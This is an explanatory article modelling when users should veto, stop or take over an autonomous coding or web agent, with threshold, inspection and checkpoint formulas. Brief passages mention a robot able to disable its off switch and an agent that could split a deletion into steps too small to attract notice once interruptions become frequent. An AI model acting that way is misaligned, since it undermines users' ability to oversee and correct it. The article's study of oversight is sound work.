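# When a Human Interrupts an Autonomous Agent: Decision and Game Models, and How They Compare with Behaviour

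## The situation and the vocabulary of the models

Autonomous agents are programs or machines that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A coding agent edits files and runs commands in a software project; a web agent clicks through sites and fills in forms; an automated car steers and brakes. The user sets the goal, watches some of what follows, and can interrupt. Interrupting means halting the agent, vetoing an action or taking over the work when the agent would otherwise have continued. Interrupting too often wastes the agent's work and the user's time, while doing so too rarely lets mistakes through. Models of interruption quantify this trade-off. They draw on decision theory, the study of one person's choices under uncertainty, and game theory, the study of choices that depend on each other.

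The subject is older than software agents. In the 1960s engineers wanted to control mechanical arms on the moon from a desk on Earth. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recalls that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown the problems caused by signal delay. To address them, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, divided the work between a person, who sets goals and monitors, and a computer at the far end, which handles the movements. The scheme also helped where there was no delay but the machine had to react faster than its operator could. Manipulators of that period had no incentive to influence whether the operator stopped them. Formal models of machines that might have such an incentive came later, notably in *The Off-Switch Game*, where Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot able to disable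 its off switch would leave the switch alone.

### The running example

A coding agent tidying a project is about to delete files it judges unused. If the user wants them gone, the deletion saves her g = 10 minutes. If she does not, perhaps because a monthly script still reads one of them, she loses h = 40 minutes to repairs. An action is *divergent* if the user would not want it were she fully informed, and p is her probability that this deletion is divergent. Interrupting takes c = 2 minutes whether or not the agent was right. She can also inspect first, which takes k = 1 minute, and learn for certain whether the deletion is divergent.

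| What the user does | Deletion is wanted | Deletion is divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it continue | +10 | −40 |
| Interrupts | −2 | −2 |
| Inspects, then interrupts only if it is divergent | +9 | −3 |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the case is ordinary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists deleting files, sending emails and making purchases as irreversible actions that always warrant approval. Its other criteria for interrupting an agent are the scope of the action, its cost, its novelty and the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. Most of these fit the symbols above. Reversibility and scope bear on h, and novelty and confidence bear on p. The rule that irreversible actions always warrant approval is harder to fit because it ignores p. If one deletion in a thousand were divergent, a user following the rule would spend a thousand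 minutes on inspections to avoid a single 40-minute loss.

### Veto, stop and takeover

A user can interrupt an agent before it acts, while it acts, or by doing the work herself, and in each case she has seen different things by the time she interrupts.

With a **veto**, she decides on a proposal before the agent executes it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) collects examples of interfaces that show a plan and let the user edit it before execution. In the running example, she sees a command and a list of file names. Nothing is lost yet, but she also can't see any effects, so the quality of her evidence depends on the description. The running example is a veto unless stated otherwise.

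With a **stop** she halts an action or run already under way. Some files may be gone, so she still bears part of h, but she has watched the agent at work, and that history seems to matter a good deal. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses recorded human interventions using the ratio of the estimated value of the agent's action to that of the best available action. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. Progress over the preceding steps did differ, and people took over after it had levelled off or dropped. A model in which the user reacts only to the current action would therefore mispredict the timing of such interventions. The finding applies less readily to a veto on a single deletion, where there may be no earlier steps to judge by.

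In a **takeover**, the user acts in the agent's place. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps during which the human is in control, and records whether the agent acts again afterwards (a "handback"). The user now sees the state of the project directly, but neither she nor anyone who later reads the log sees what the agent would have done next, so it is hard to tell from such data whether the takeover was necessary.

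The cost c depends on which of these the software offers and how well. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses automatic parking as an illustration. A driver may pause the car until a group of children has passed, or take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree. After an emergency stop, by contrast, someone has to restart the system, and Herrmann argues that people therefore avoid emergency stops and let the process run. He derives his taxonomy analytically rather than from data on users, and he uses "intervention" only for temporary changes. Here, "interruption" also includes halting the agent for good. The 2 minutes in the example stand for a stop from which the agent can easily resume.

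### What a model has to specify

A model of this situation must specify the order of moves, and clock time is a poor guide to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the order depends on whether a player knows the other's move before choosing her own. For example, a user who writes "never delete without asking" into a settings file has moved first only if the agent reads the file before acting.

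The models also specify who knows what. A player's *type* is what that player knows and the other does not. For example, the user's type includes whether she still needs the files, and the agent's type includes whether it has come across a script that reads them. Saying that an agent "knows" something here means only that its behaviour can depend on it.

The simplest assumption about payoffs is a *common payoff*, where the agent gains and loses exactly the same minutes as the user, though the two may know different things. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks might instead count a completed deletion as a success, whatever the user thinks of it.

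Last is the rule by which the user chooses. She may pick the better option every time. She may be *noisily rational*, usually picking the better option and erring more often when the two are close in value. Real users also weigh things that the table leaves out. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people sharing a workspace with an agent, identifies four factors in the choice of whether and how to step in:

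- whether the user has a mental model of what the agent can do, that is, beliefs about its behaviour that may be wrong;
- how important her own current work is compared with the agent's;
- which way of intervening she prefers;
- how she expects the agent to respond.

The second of these means that c varies from moment to moment. The fourth is harder to fit in, because the table assumes that an interruption works.

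### Value and belief

*Expected utility* is the average value of an option, with each outcome weighted by its probability. At p = 0.1, letting the deletion continue is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 minutes, compared with −2 for interrupting. At p = 0.5 it is worth −15, so interrupting is better. The probability at which the two options are equal is the *interruption threshold*, which the next section derives. Maximising expected utility is the prevailing standard of rational choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among the main challenges to it. A user who gives the 40-minute repair more weight than this calculation does would interrupt at a lower probability.

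A *belief* is a probability such as p, and *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising it on new evidence. Suppose that a script elsewhere in the project mentions one of the files in 90% of divergent deletions and 10% of wanted ones. Out of 1,000 deletions with p = 0.1, 100 are divergent and 900 are wanted, and 90 in each group come with a mention. A user who finds a mention should therefore revise her belief from 0.1 to 90/180 = 0.5. If she looks and finds none, she should revise it to 10/820, or about 0.012.

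### Decision model or game

In a *decision model*, the agent proposes the deletion regardless of what the user is likely to do, so her policy does not affect p. In a *game*, the agent's behaviour depends on the prospect of being stopped. One way to tell which is needed is to imagine that the user starts interrupting twice as often. If the agent would go on proposing the same deletions as before, a decision model is enough. If it would ask more, ask less, or split the deletion into steps too small to attract notice, then p depends on her policy, and an estimate of p from last month's logs may mislead her.

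An agent can react this way without reasoning about its user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that game theorists call an action "chosen" without implying any deliberation, and that they apply game theory to dispositions built in by selection. Training on interrupted runs could build a similar disposition into a coding agent.

The distinction also matters for the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot never does strictly better by waiting for the human's choice if that choice is random and unrelated to the action's value to her.

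### The equilibrium concepts

A small game built on the example defines the remaining terms. Only the agent can see whether a script mentions the files, which happens in 18% of cases. The agent may delete the files at once, drop the idea (worth 0), or ask and wait for the user's decision, which is called *deference*. If the agent asks, the user may approve without reading the request, inspect, or refuse, which loses the usual 2 minutes. Both players receive the same payoff. The table gives the average result in minutes.

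| What happens | Script mentions a file (p = 0.5) | No mention (p ≈ 0.012) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes at once, or asks and the user approves unread | −15 | 9.4 |
| Agent drops the deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Agent asks and the user inspects | 3 | 8.9 |
| Agent asks and the user refuses | −2 | −2 |

A *strategy* is a complete rule for how a player acts, such as "ask after a mention, otherwise delete". A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other player's strategy. If the user inspects every ask, this rule is the agent's best response. After a mention, asking yields 3, while the other actions yield 0 and −15. Without a mention, deleting yields 9.4, while the next best action yields 8.9. If the agent follows this rule, the user's best response is to inspect.

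A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This pair is one, and it yields 8.24 minutes per planned deletion. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which the user approves every ask without reading it. Asking is then useless to the agent, which does best to drop the deletion after a mention and delete otherwise, for an average of 7.7 minutes. Since the agent never asks, the user gains nothing by deciding to read asks. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne 2005) gives a two-by-two game that also has two equilibria, where both players are better off in one than in the other but neither can get there alone.

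*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is the version for games with private information. It includes the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Each strategy must be best given those beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In the better equilibrium, the agent asks only after finding a mention, so the user infers that p = 0.5 and inspects. This is a *credible ask*, meaning one that she correctly takes as evidence of a problem. In the worse equilibrium, the agent never asks, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the user should believe if it did. This equilibrium holds if she would treat an unexpected ask as a routine query from an agent that had found no mention.

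*Commitment* changes the order of moves. In a *Stackelberg* game, one player fixes a strategy first, and the other sees it and responds. The first player can choose a strategy by backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines as solving for the last move first and working back. Here the user works out that a promise to inspect every ask would lead the agent to ask after a mention, so she makes the promise and gets the 8.24 minutes. This works only if the agent knows of the promise.

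The *team optimum* is the best pair of strategies the two players could choose together. In the example it is again the pair worth 8.24; asking about every deletion and inspecting each time would yield only 7.8. Under a common payoff, the team optimum is always an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by changing strategy, the team would gain too, and the pair would not be the best. But not every equilibrium is a team optimum; the one worth 7.7 is not. When payoffs differ, there may be no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Osborne's example is matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they do not. The only equilibrium is for each to choose heads half the time. A user who checks at random on an agent whose goals differ from the user's is in a similar position.

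Osborne also describes equilibrium as a stable pattern of behaviour, reached when members of large populations meet at random, repeatedly, until everyone has learned from experience what to expect from the other side and no one has reason to change. A developer who has supervised the same coding agent for months might be close to that state. A developer in her first week with a new agent lacks that experience, and the definition gives no reason to expect equilibrium play from her.

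## When interrupting is worth it for the user

In a decision model, the agent does not react to the user's policy, so the user only has to work out which option is worth more to her.

### The interruption threshold

If the user lets the deletion run, she gains g with probability 1 − p and loses h with probability p, for an average of (1 − p)g − ph. If she stops it, she gets −c either way. Stopping is therefore better when

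−c > (1 − p)g − ph, which rearranges to p > (g + c)/(g + h).

In the example the threshold is 12/50 = 0.24, which can also be derived from the time lost to each of the two possible mistakes. Stopping a wanted deletion leaves her with −2 instead of +10, so she loses g + c = 12 minutes. Letting a divergent deletion run leaves her with −40 instead of −2, so she loses h − c = 38 minutes. The threshold is 12/(12 + 38), the loss from a wrong stop as a share of the two losses combined. Because a missed divergence loses her about three times as much time as a wrong stop, she should stop even a deletion that has a 70% chance of being wanted, if she cannot check it.

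| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Repairs take 400 minutes instead of 40 | 0.03 |
| Repairs take 20 minutes | 0.40 |
| Interrupting costs nothing | 0.20 |
| Interrupting takes 10 minutes | 0.40 |
| The deletion saves 30 minutes instead of 10 | 0.46 |
| The deletion saves nothing | 0.05 |

Each extra minute of c raises the threshold by 0.02. At c = 40, stopping takes as much time as the damage would, so it is never worthwhile. A higher g also raises the threshold, since more useful work justifies more risk.

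Doctors have used this calculation for decades to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. It goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). Treating the patient corresponds to interrupting the agent, and disease corresponds to divergence. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which clinicians decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied a threshold of about 80% for stable inpatients and 3.4% for unstable ones, for whom a missed diagnosis is more dangerous. In the formula, the threshold also falls as h rises.

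Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, derives a threshold of the same form for a warehouse operator supervising a robot. A fast retrieval from a shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and overseeing the robot carries no penalty. The operator should step in when the probability of a bad shelf exceeds 430/1270, or about 0.34. She puts it at 0.30, so she lets the robot proceed. If overseeing carried a penalty of 100, her threshold would rise to 530/1270, or about 0.42. The robot's request for her attention also carries a penalty of 100 in this model, but this does not affect her threshold because her choice only matters once the robot has asked, and by then the team has already incurred the penalty.

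### Looking before deciding

The user can also inspect the deletion first. If inspection always gives the right answer, she keeps g when the deletion is wanted, loses c when it is divergent, and loses k in both cases. Her average is (1 − p)g − pc − k, or 7.8 minutes at p = 0.1, compared with 5 minutes if she lets the deletion run uninspected.

Inspection is only useful if it might change her decision. When p is low she would otherwise let the deletion run, so inspecting saves her h − c whenever it reveals a divergence. This is worth the cost when p(h − c) > k, that is, when p > k/(h − c) = 1/38, or about 0.026. When p is high she would otherwise stop the deletion, and inspecting saves g + c whenever the deletion turns out to be wanted. This is worth the cost when (1 − p)(g + c) > k, that is, when p < 1 − k/(g + c) = 11/12, or about 0.917. Her best policy therefore has three regions:

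- below 0.026, let the deletion run unseen;
- between 0.026 and 0.917, inspect it;
- above 0.917, stop it unseen.

Pauker and Kassirer's rule for doctors has the same shape: withhold treatment at low probabilities, treat at high ones, and test in between.

The middle region is wide because inspecting takes only a minute, much less time than either mistake would waste. If inspecting took 5 minutes, the region would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.58. Inspection is most valuable at p = 0.24, where the user is otherwise indifferent between her options. There it saves 9.12 minutes on average, before subtracting the inspection time k. If k were greater than 9.12 minutes, she should never inspect, and the single threshold of 0.24 would apply again.

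The lower limit also shows when the rule of approving every irreversible action makes sense. At p = 0.001, a one-minute inspection is worthwhile only when h − c exceeds 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The difference could easily be that large for deleting a production database, but not for deleting temporary files left over from a build.

### When inspection misses things

A user reading a list of file names will not always spot the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the example, the agent might not display the monthly script, the user might miss it because it is far down the page, or she might see it and wrongly assume that nobody runs it any more.

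Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on noisy evidence, describes such an inspection by two rates. The *hit rate*, r, is the share of divergent deletions that make her suspicious. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of wanted deletions that do. If she stops whenever she is suspicious, inspecting is worth

(1 − p)[(1 − f)g − fc] − p[rc + (1 − r)h] − k.

Suppose that r = 0.8, f = 0.1 and p = 0.1. A wanted deletion then gains the user 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 minutes on average, and a divergent one loses 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6. Weighting the gain by 0.9 and the loss by 0.1, then subtracting the minute spent inspecting, gives a net gain of 5.96 minutes. This is still better than the 5 minutes from letting the deletion run unseen, but most of the advantage of perfect inspection is gone.

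Out of 1,000 deletions, 80 are divergent and look wrong to her (an alarm), and 90 are wanted but also raise an alarm. The probability of divergence is therefore 80/170, or about 0.47, after an alarm and 20/830, or about 0.024, without one. Her threshold of 0.24 lies between the two, so she is right to act on what she finds. If both probabilities were on the same side of the threshold, the inspection could not change her decision and would waste a minute.

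The table gives the average result in minutes for different values of p.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run unseen | 9.5 | 5.0 | −15.0 | −37.5 |
| Inspect perfectly | 8.9 | 7.8 | 3.0 | −2.4 |
| Inspect with 80% hits and 10% false alarms | 7.6 | 6.0 | −1.4 | −9.7 |
| Stop it unseen | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With the imperfect inspection, the range of p in which the user should look narrows to between 0.07 and 0.53. Some medical formulas for these limits leave out the cost of the test, and here they would give 0.04 and 0.59. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a costly test may not be worth doing even between such limits, especially just above the lower one. At p = 0.05, for example, an alarm would be enough to make the user stop the agent, but alarms are too rare to justify spending a minute reading on every inspection.

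#### Sensitivity and criterion

Two inspectors can have different hit rates because one is better at telling divergent actions from others or is quicker to call something suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. The standard version treats the evidence as a single number that is higher on average for divergent actions than for others, with the same bell-shaped spread for both. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It equals z(r) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the user in the example, it is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12.

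The *decision criterion* is the amount of evidence she needs before she stops. Its usual measure, β, is how many times more likely the evidence at her cut-off is under divergence than under a wanted deletion. Applied to the example, the formula for the best criterion in Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, becomes

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(g + c)/(h − c)] = 9 × 12/38 ≈ 2.84.

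Evidence 2.84 times as likely under divergence raises her belief from 0.1 to 0.24, so this criterion is equivalent to the interruption threshold. Her actual rates imply β ≈ 1.6, which means she stops on somewhat too little evidence. With the better criterion she would have about 72% hits and 6% false alarms, but inspecting would be worth 6.07 minutes instead of 5.96, so an error of this size in the criterion makes little difference.

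A large error greatly reduces the value of inspecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies these measures to language models that review recommendations, and illustrates them with a hit rate of 99%, which would look excellent on its own, and a false-alarm rate of 58%. The sensitivity is again 2.12, but if the user in the example had these rates and stopped at every alarm, inspecting would be worth only 1.5 minutes, far less than not looking at all.

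Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments in which people adjusted their criterion too little for the signal's frequency and the payoffs, a tendency known as "sluggish beta". The tasks studied include industrial inspection, examination of dental images and military target detection. A user with the same tendency would stop too many deletions when divergence is rare and too few when it is common.

Users also have trouble knowing their own hit rate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents at work. The share of defects they detected varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. Although they tested the agents' work and looked over the results, they did not run the particular check that would have revealed a defect with no visible symptoms. In the running example, with 10% false alarms and p = 0.1, inspection has to catch about 55% of divergent deletions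 to be worth a minute of the user's time. A user who caught 30% would average 4.1 minutes, which is worse than letting every deletion run without inspection. If she believed she caught 80%, she would put the probability of divergence after a clean inspection at 0.024, when it was about 0.08.

### Alarms from software

Software can also inspect deletions, for example by searching the project for references to each file, and flag the suspicious ones. How often its alarms are right depends on how common divergence is. In the experiment in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of the products were faulty, and alarms were right 90% of the time from the better of two detection systems and 70% from the weaker one. If the same systems monitored deletions of which a tenth were divergent, their alarms would be right only 50% and 21% of the time. Since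 21% is below the threshold of 24%, the user should let a deletion run even if the weaker system has flagged it, unless she has evidence of her own.

If she does have evidence of her own, Meyer and Kuchar's analysis implies that she should shift her criterion according to the checker's output. If the checker has 80% hits and 10% false alarms, she should divide the β she requires by 8 after an alarm, from 2.84 to 0.36, and so interrupt even when her own evidence is mildly reassuring. If the checker is silent, she should instead multiply 2.84 by 4.5, which raises β to about 12.8.

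The gain from combining a person with a checker is often small. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and a checker, each with a sensitivity of 1, can reach about 1.3 together. If the checker has a sensitivity of 2, adding the person raises it only to about 2.06. These are upper limits, since the calculation assumes the two have independent information. A user who reads the agent's summary of its plan would gain less from a checker that reads the same summary.

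The gain can also become a loss if the user trusts a poor aid too much and does worse than she would have alone, or overrules a very good aid and does worse than it would have alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people mostly gave too little weight to valid aids and too much to worthless ones. In one simulated production task, participants kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system.

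Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure a person's contribution as the share of uncertainty about her action that remains once the aid's output is known. This share is 0 if she always does what the aid indicates, and 1 if her action is unrelated to its output. In two laboratory experiments, people who were poor at the classification task relied too little on a system that was better at it, and so contributed more to the outcome than they should have. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a person supervises well. A user who stops exactly the deletions that the checker flags scores 0, but this may be her best policy if the checker judges deletions much better than she does.

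### What an interruption costs

So far c has been 2 minutes. In practice it stands for several costs, and the formula handles some of them better than others.

| Cost | Example | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong stop | The files were useless and are still there | g, in full |
| Restart | The user explains the task again | c |
| Lost work | The stop discards edits the agent has already made | c, but the loss may depend on whether the agent was right |
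| Switching attention | The user leaves her own work and has to find her place again | c and k, but the amount varies |
| Social awkwardness | A colleague who set up the agent sees her stop it | c, if she can put a number on it |

The formula handles a wrong stop well, at least when the only harm is the lost benefit. Restarting is also straightforward to account for, and researchers can measure its effects. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies web agents whose users change the request partway through a task. It compares each interrupted run with an uninterrupted run of the same task, counting actions and output tokens (the units of text a model generates). It also records how many runs succeed within a given number of actions after the interruption. These measures describe the effect on the agent, so they have to be converted into the user's minutes. The time lost to restarting will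 vary from run to run, but the formula requires only the average.

Lost work is harder because the loss may depend on whether the agent was right. Suppose that stopping the deletion also discards 15 minutes of earlier edits, which are only useful if the agent has understood the task. A wrong stop then has a direct cost of 17 minutes and a justified one still costs 2. The general threshold is

(g + c₁)/(g + c₁ + h − c₂),

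where c₁ is the cost of stopping a wanted action and c₂ the cost of stopping a divergent one. Here it is 27/65, or about 0.42. Entering 17 for c in the original formula would give 0.54, and the user would let too much through. The general version also covers stops that do damage themselves, a risk that Gaube and colleagues include among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. Halting a database migration halfway might leave the database unusable. If that is worse than the divergence, c₂ exceeds h and she should let the migration finish even if she is certain that she does not want it.

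Timing matters for a similar reason. Once a deletion is under way, only what is still to come counts. If the saving and the damage both build up evenly and half the files are gone, g is 5, h is 20 and c is still 2, so the threshold rises to 7/25 = 0.28. When nine-tenths of the files are gone, the threshold is 0.6.

The cost of switching attention depends on the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies an agent's questions to its user, which also break her concentration. It subtracts from the agent's reward the attention cost of the session multiplied by λ, the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. Since λ differs between users and is unknown in advance, the paper reports the value of λ at which two policies are equally good. We can do the same for k. At p = 0.1, perfect inspection is worthwhile if k is below 3.8 minutes, and imperfect inspection if k is below 1.96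 minutes. A developer in the middle of a difficult bug might well consider a one-minute distraction worse than losing 3.8 minutes.

The formula also treats every decision separately, but the tenth request in an hour is probably more annoying than the first, and she may read it less carefully, which would lower r. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that the relevant cost for AI agents includes the burden of confirming steps, not just economic costs. How to space the checks is therefore a separate problem.

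The formula accounts for social awkwardness less well than for any other drawback of interrupting. Gaube and colleagues list reputational damage among the factors that affect whether an intervention is feasible, and the overseer's risk tolerance and sense of responsibility among those that affect whether she is willing to act. A user could in principle convert these into minutes. But her embarrassment depends on who is watching and whether the stop turns out to be justified, and she may feel worse about harm she causes than about harm she allows.

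Studies in medicine provide some evidence for such an asymmetry. In those that de Rooij and colleagues review, most physicians would not treat suspected tuberculosis at a probability below 20–50%, while calculations based on expected utility put the threshold at around 2–3%. One explanation they consider is that clinicians give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment. The data on regret are mixed. Including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% among 28 health professionals in Rwanda, but lowered it from 2.9% to 2.0% among 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. If users feel about stopping an agent as these physicians seem to feel about treating, they will interrupt too late. But a user who launched the agent may regard its mistakes as her own, which could lead her to interrupt too early.

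Such feelings would be hard to separate from ordinary effort. A user who stops the deletion only when p exceeds 0.5 is behaving as if interrupting took her 15 minutes instead of 2. She might dread the awkwardness, be deep in other work, or have underestimated the damage. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a model of people taking over from robots, uses a single constant c for the effort of intervening, so a value of c estimated from behaviour could reflect any of these causes.

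## How often to check and how long to wait

An agent tidying a whole project may run hundreds of commands. A user who checks each one for a minute could spend longer reading than the agent spends working. But if she looks only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled all the work that followed.

### The interval between checks

Suppose that each step takes the agent s minutes and goes wrong with probability λ, and that all work after a wrong step is useless until someone notices. The user checks after every n steps. A check takes k minutes and always reveals an error. Spread over the interval, checking takes k/n minutes per step. An error falls on average halfway between two checks, so it wastes about ns/2 minutes of work. With λ errors per step, the waste is λns/2 minutes per step, and the total is

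k/n + λns/2.

The first part falls as n grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −k/n² + λs/2, is zero, which gives

n = √(2k/(λs)).

With illustrative values of k = 1, λ = 0.02 and s = 0.5, the best interval is √200, or about 14 steps (7 minutes of work). The formula is approximate because it ignores errors the agent makes while redoing work. An exact calculation divides the length of an interval, ns + k, by the average number of correct steps before the first error in it, and this ratio is smallest at 13 steps.

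The user does not need to find the best interval precisely. By the exact calculation, 100 correct steps take about 66 minutes if she checks every 14 steps, 70 if she checks every 7 and 71 if she checks every 28. They take 153 minutes if she checks every step and 120 if she checks every 100.

| Change to the example | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 14 steps |
| The agent makes a quarter as many errors | 28 steps |
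| A check takes 4 minutes | 28 steps |
| The user does other work meanwhile and values a wasted agent minute at a quarter of her own | 28 steps |
| Each check misses 20% of errors, independently of earlier checks | 12 steps |
| The user cannot tell where an error began and restarts from the last check | 10 steps |

Reading a longer stretch of work usually takes longer. If a check takes one minute plus two seconds for every step since the last check, reading adds two seconds per step whatever the interval, so only the fixed minute belongs in the formula.

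Computer operators faced the same problem decades ago. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young worked out how often a long job should save its state so that a failure would not force a restart from the beginning. His interval between saves is the square root of twice the saving time multiplied by the average time between failures. In the agent example, errors are s/λ = 25 minutes apart on average, and √(2 × 1 × 25) is again about 7 minutes. Young applied the rule to an IBM machine that had 19.5 errors a week and took 15 seconds to save, and the best interval was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used his formula for fifty years. Large modern systems do most of the saving in the background, so only the few seconds that hold up the job are counted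 as saving time. A user can't check in the background in this way, because reading takes up her time even if the agent keeps working.

Young assumed that operators notice a failure almost as soon as it happens, so they lose only the work done since the last save. An agent's error may go unnoticed until the user's next check, in which case the user loses the work done after the error. Both losses average half an interval, which is why the formulas agree.

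He also treated failures as random, though he admitted that in practice they cluster, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." Agents' failures probably cluster too. If an agent has misread the request, correcting a single step may leave the misreading in place, so the user should check again sooner than the formula indicates.

The formula fails in a different way if errors compound. Suppose that repair time grows with the square of the number of steps since the error, and is 5 minutes after 10 steps, as in the original example. The best interval is then about 11 steps. It is also less sensitive to the time a check takes, because it grows with the cube root of that time. If a check takes eight times as long, the interval only doubles.

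When a step could do harm that nobody can undo, the user has to decide before it runs, using the limits for a single decision, rather than adjust the spacing of checks. A check five steps after a deletion would show her that the files are gone but would not bring them back. With 40 minutes at stake, inspection was worthwhile above a probability of about 0.026. An average step in this example, at 0.02, is just below that limit, but a deletion at 0.1 is well above it. A sensible policy would therefore combine periodic checks on recoverable work with a veto on the few steps that are both risky and irreversible.

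### A schedule based on how users repair errors

Finding an error and explaining it to the agent also take time. *When Should Users Check?* reports an initial study in which eight people supervised existing agents on five tasks each, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants checked whether the result was right, went through the history from the start to diagnose the problem, corrected the first wrong step, and then waited while the agent redid the rest. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take control at any time, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look.

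The paper's model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected time to a correct result. If the user last confirmed step i and will next check after step j, the expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)].

C is the time to confirm the work, and V is the lowest expected time from a given step onwards. The sum covers every step m where the first error could occur. D is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, F is the time to explain the fix, and R is the time to redo steps m to j. The last step always has a check, so the calculation starts there, as in the backward induction described earlier.

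In a simulated 16-step task with a fragile stretch in the middle, the checkpoints were closer together in that stretch. In a version with identical steps, reliability strongly affected how often checks were needed. At a success rate of 70% or less per step, the model placed a check after nearly every step, but at 99% only the final check was needed. The square-root formula, with diagnosis time added to s, gives intervals of about 2 steps at 70% and 12 steps at 99%. A 12-step interval is close enough to the full 16 steps that an extra check would take more time than it saved.

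In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents with planted mistakes. They did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by the model's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| *Overcooked*, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

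The average time fell 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Users spent less time diagnosing mistakes and redoing work, and each confirmation was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

The saving in ordinary use could well be smaller. Every run in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the assumed success rates about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. Runs with several mistakes would tend to increase the saving. Participants also saw only a loading screen between checks, so the experiment does not show whether scheduled checks work better than letting users watch and interrupt whenever they like.

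A further simulation suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact placement, at least when steps are similar. It compared the model's schedule with checks placed at random, averaging 5,000 runs for each frequency. The model's schedule did only slightly better than random checks at the best frequency. A developer who lacks the data for the full model might therefore get most of the benefit from the square-root formula.

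The model evaluates schedules only by the time they take. The paper leaves irreversible actions to future work and suggests mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes ones. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at them. A user who overestimates the agent may find the best schedule annoying.

### Letting the last look decide the next

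A fixed schedule ignores what the user saw at her last check. Psychologists studying instrument panels in the 1960s faced this problem. John Senders began with the signal-processing theorem that an observer can reconstruct a fluctuating signal only by sampling it at least twice per cycle of its fastest component. An observer should therefore look at a dial 2W times per second, where W is the frequency of the dial's fastest component in cycles per second (its *bandwidth*).

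*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes his experiments. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and their glances per second followed the line 0.05 + 2.44W, close to the theory. With six dials and another five students, the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The fastest dial got about 0.47 glances per second where the theory required 0.96, while the slowest got 0.20 where 0.06 would have been enough. One explanation is that people forgot what the slow dials had shown and looked again. Someone supervising several agents could make the same mistake, checking quiet ones too often and busy ones too rarely.

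When the process speeds up, Senders' rule requires a larger increase in checking than the square-root formula does. If W doubles, the observer must look twice as often, because the aim is to track the signal regardless of effort. If λ doubles, the user should check only about 1.4 times as often, because she weighs each check against the work it saves and accepts somewhat more waste.

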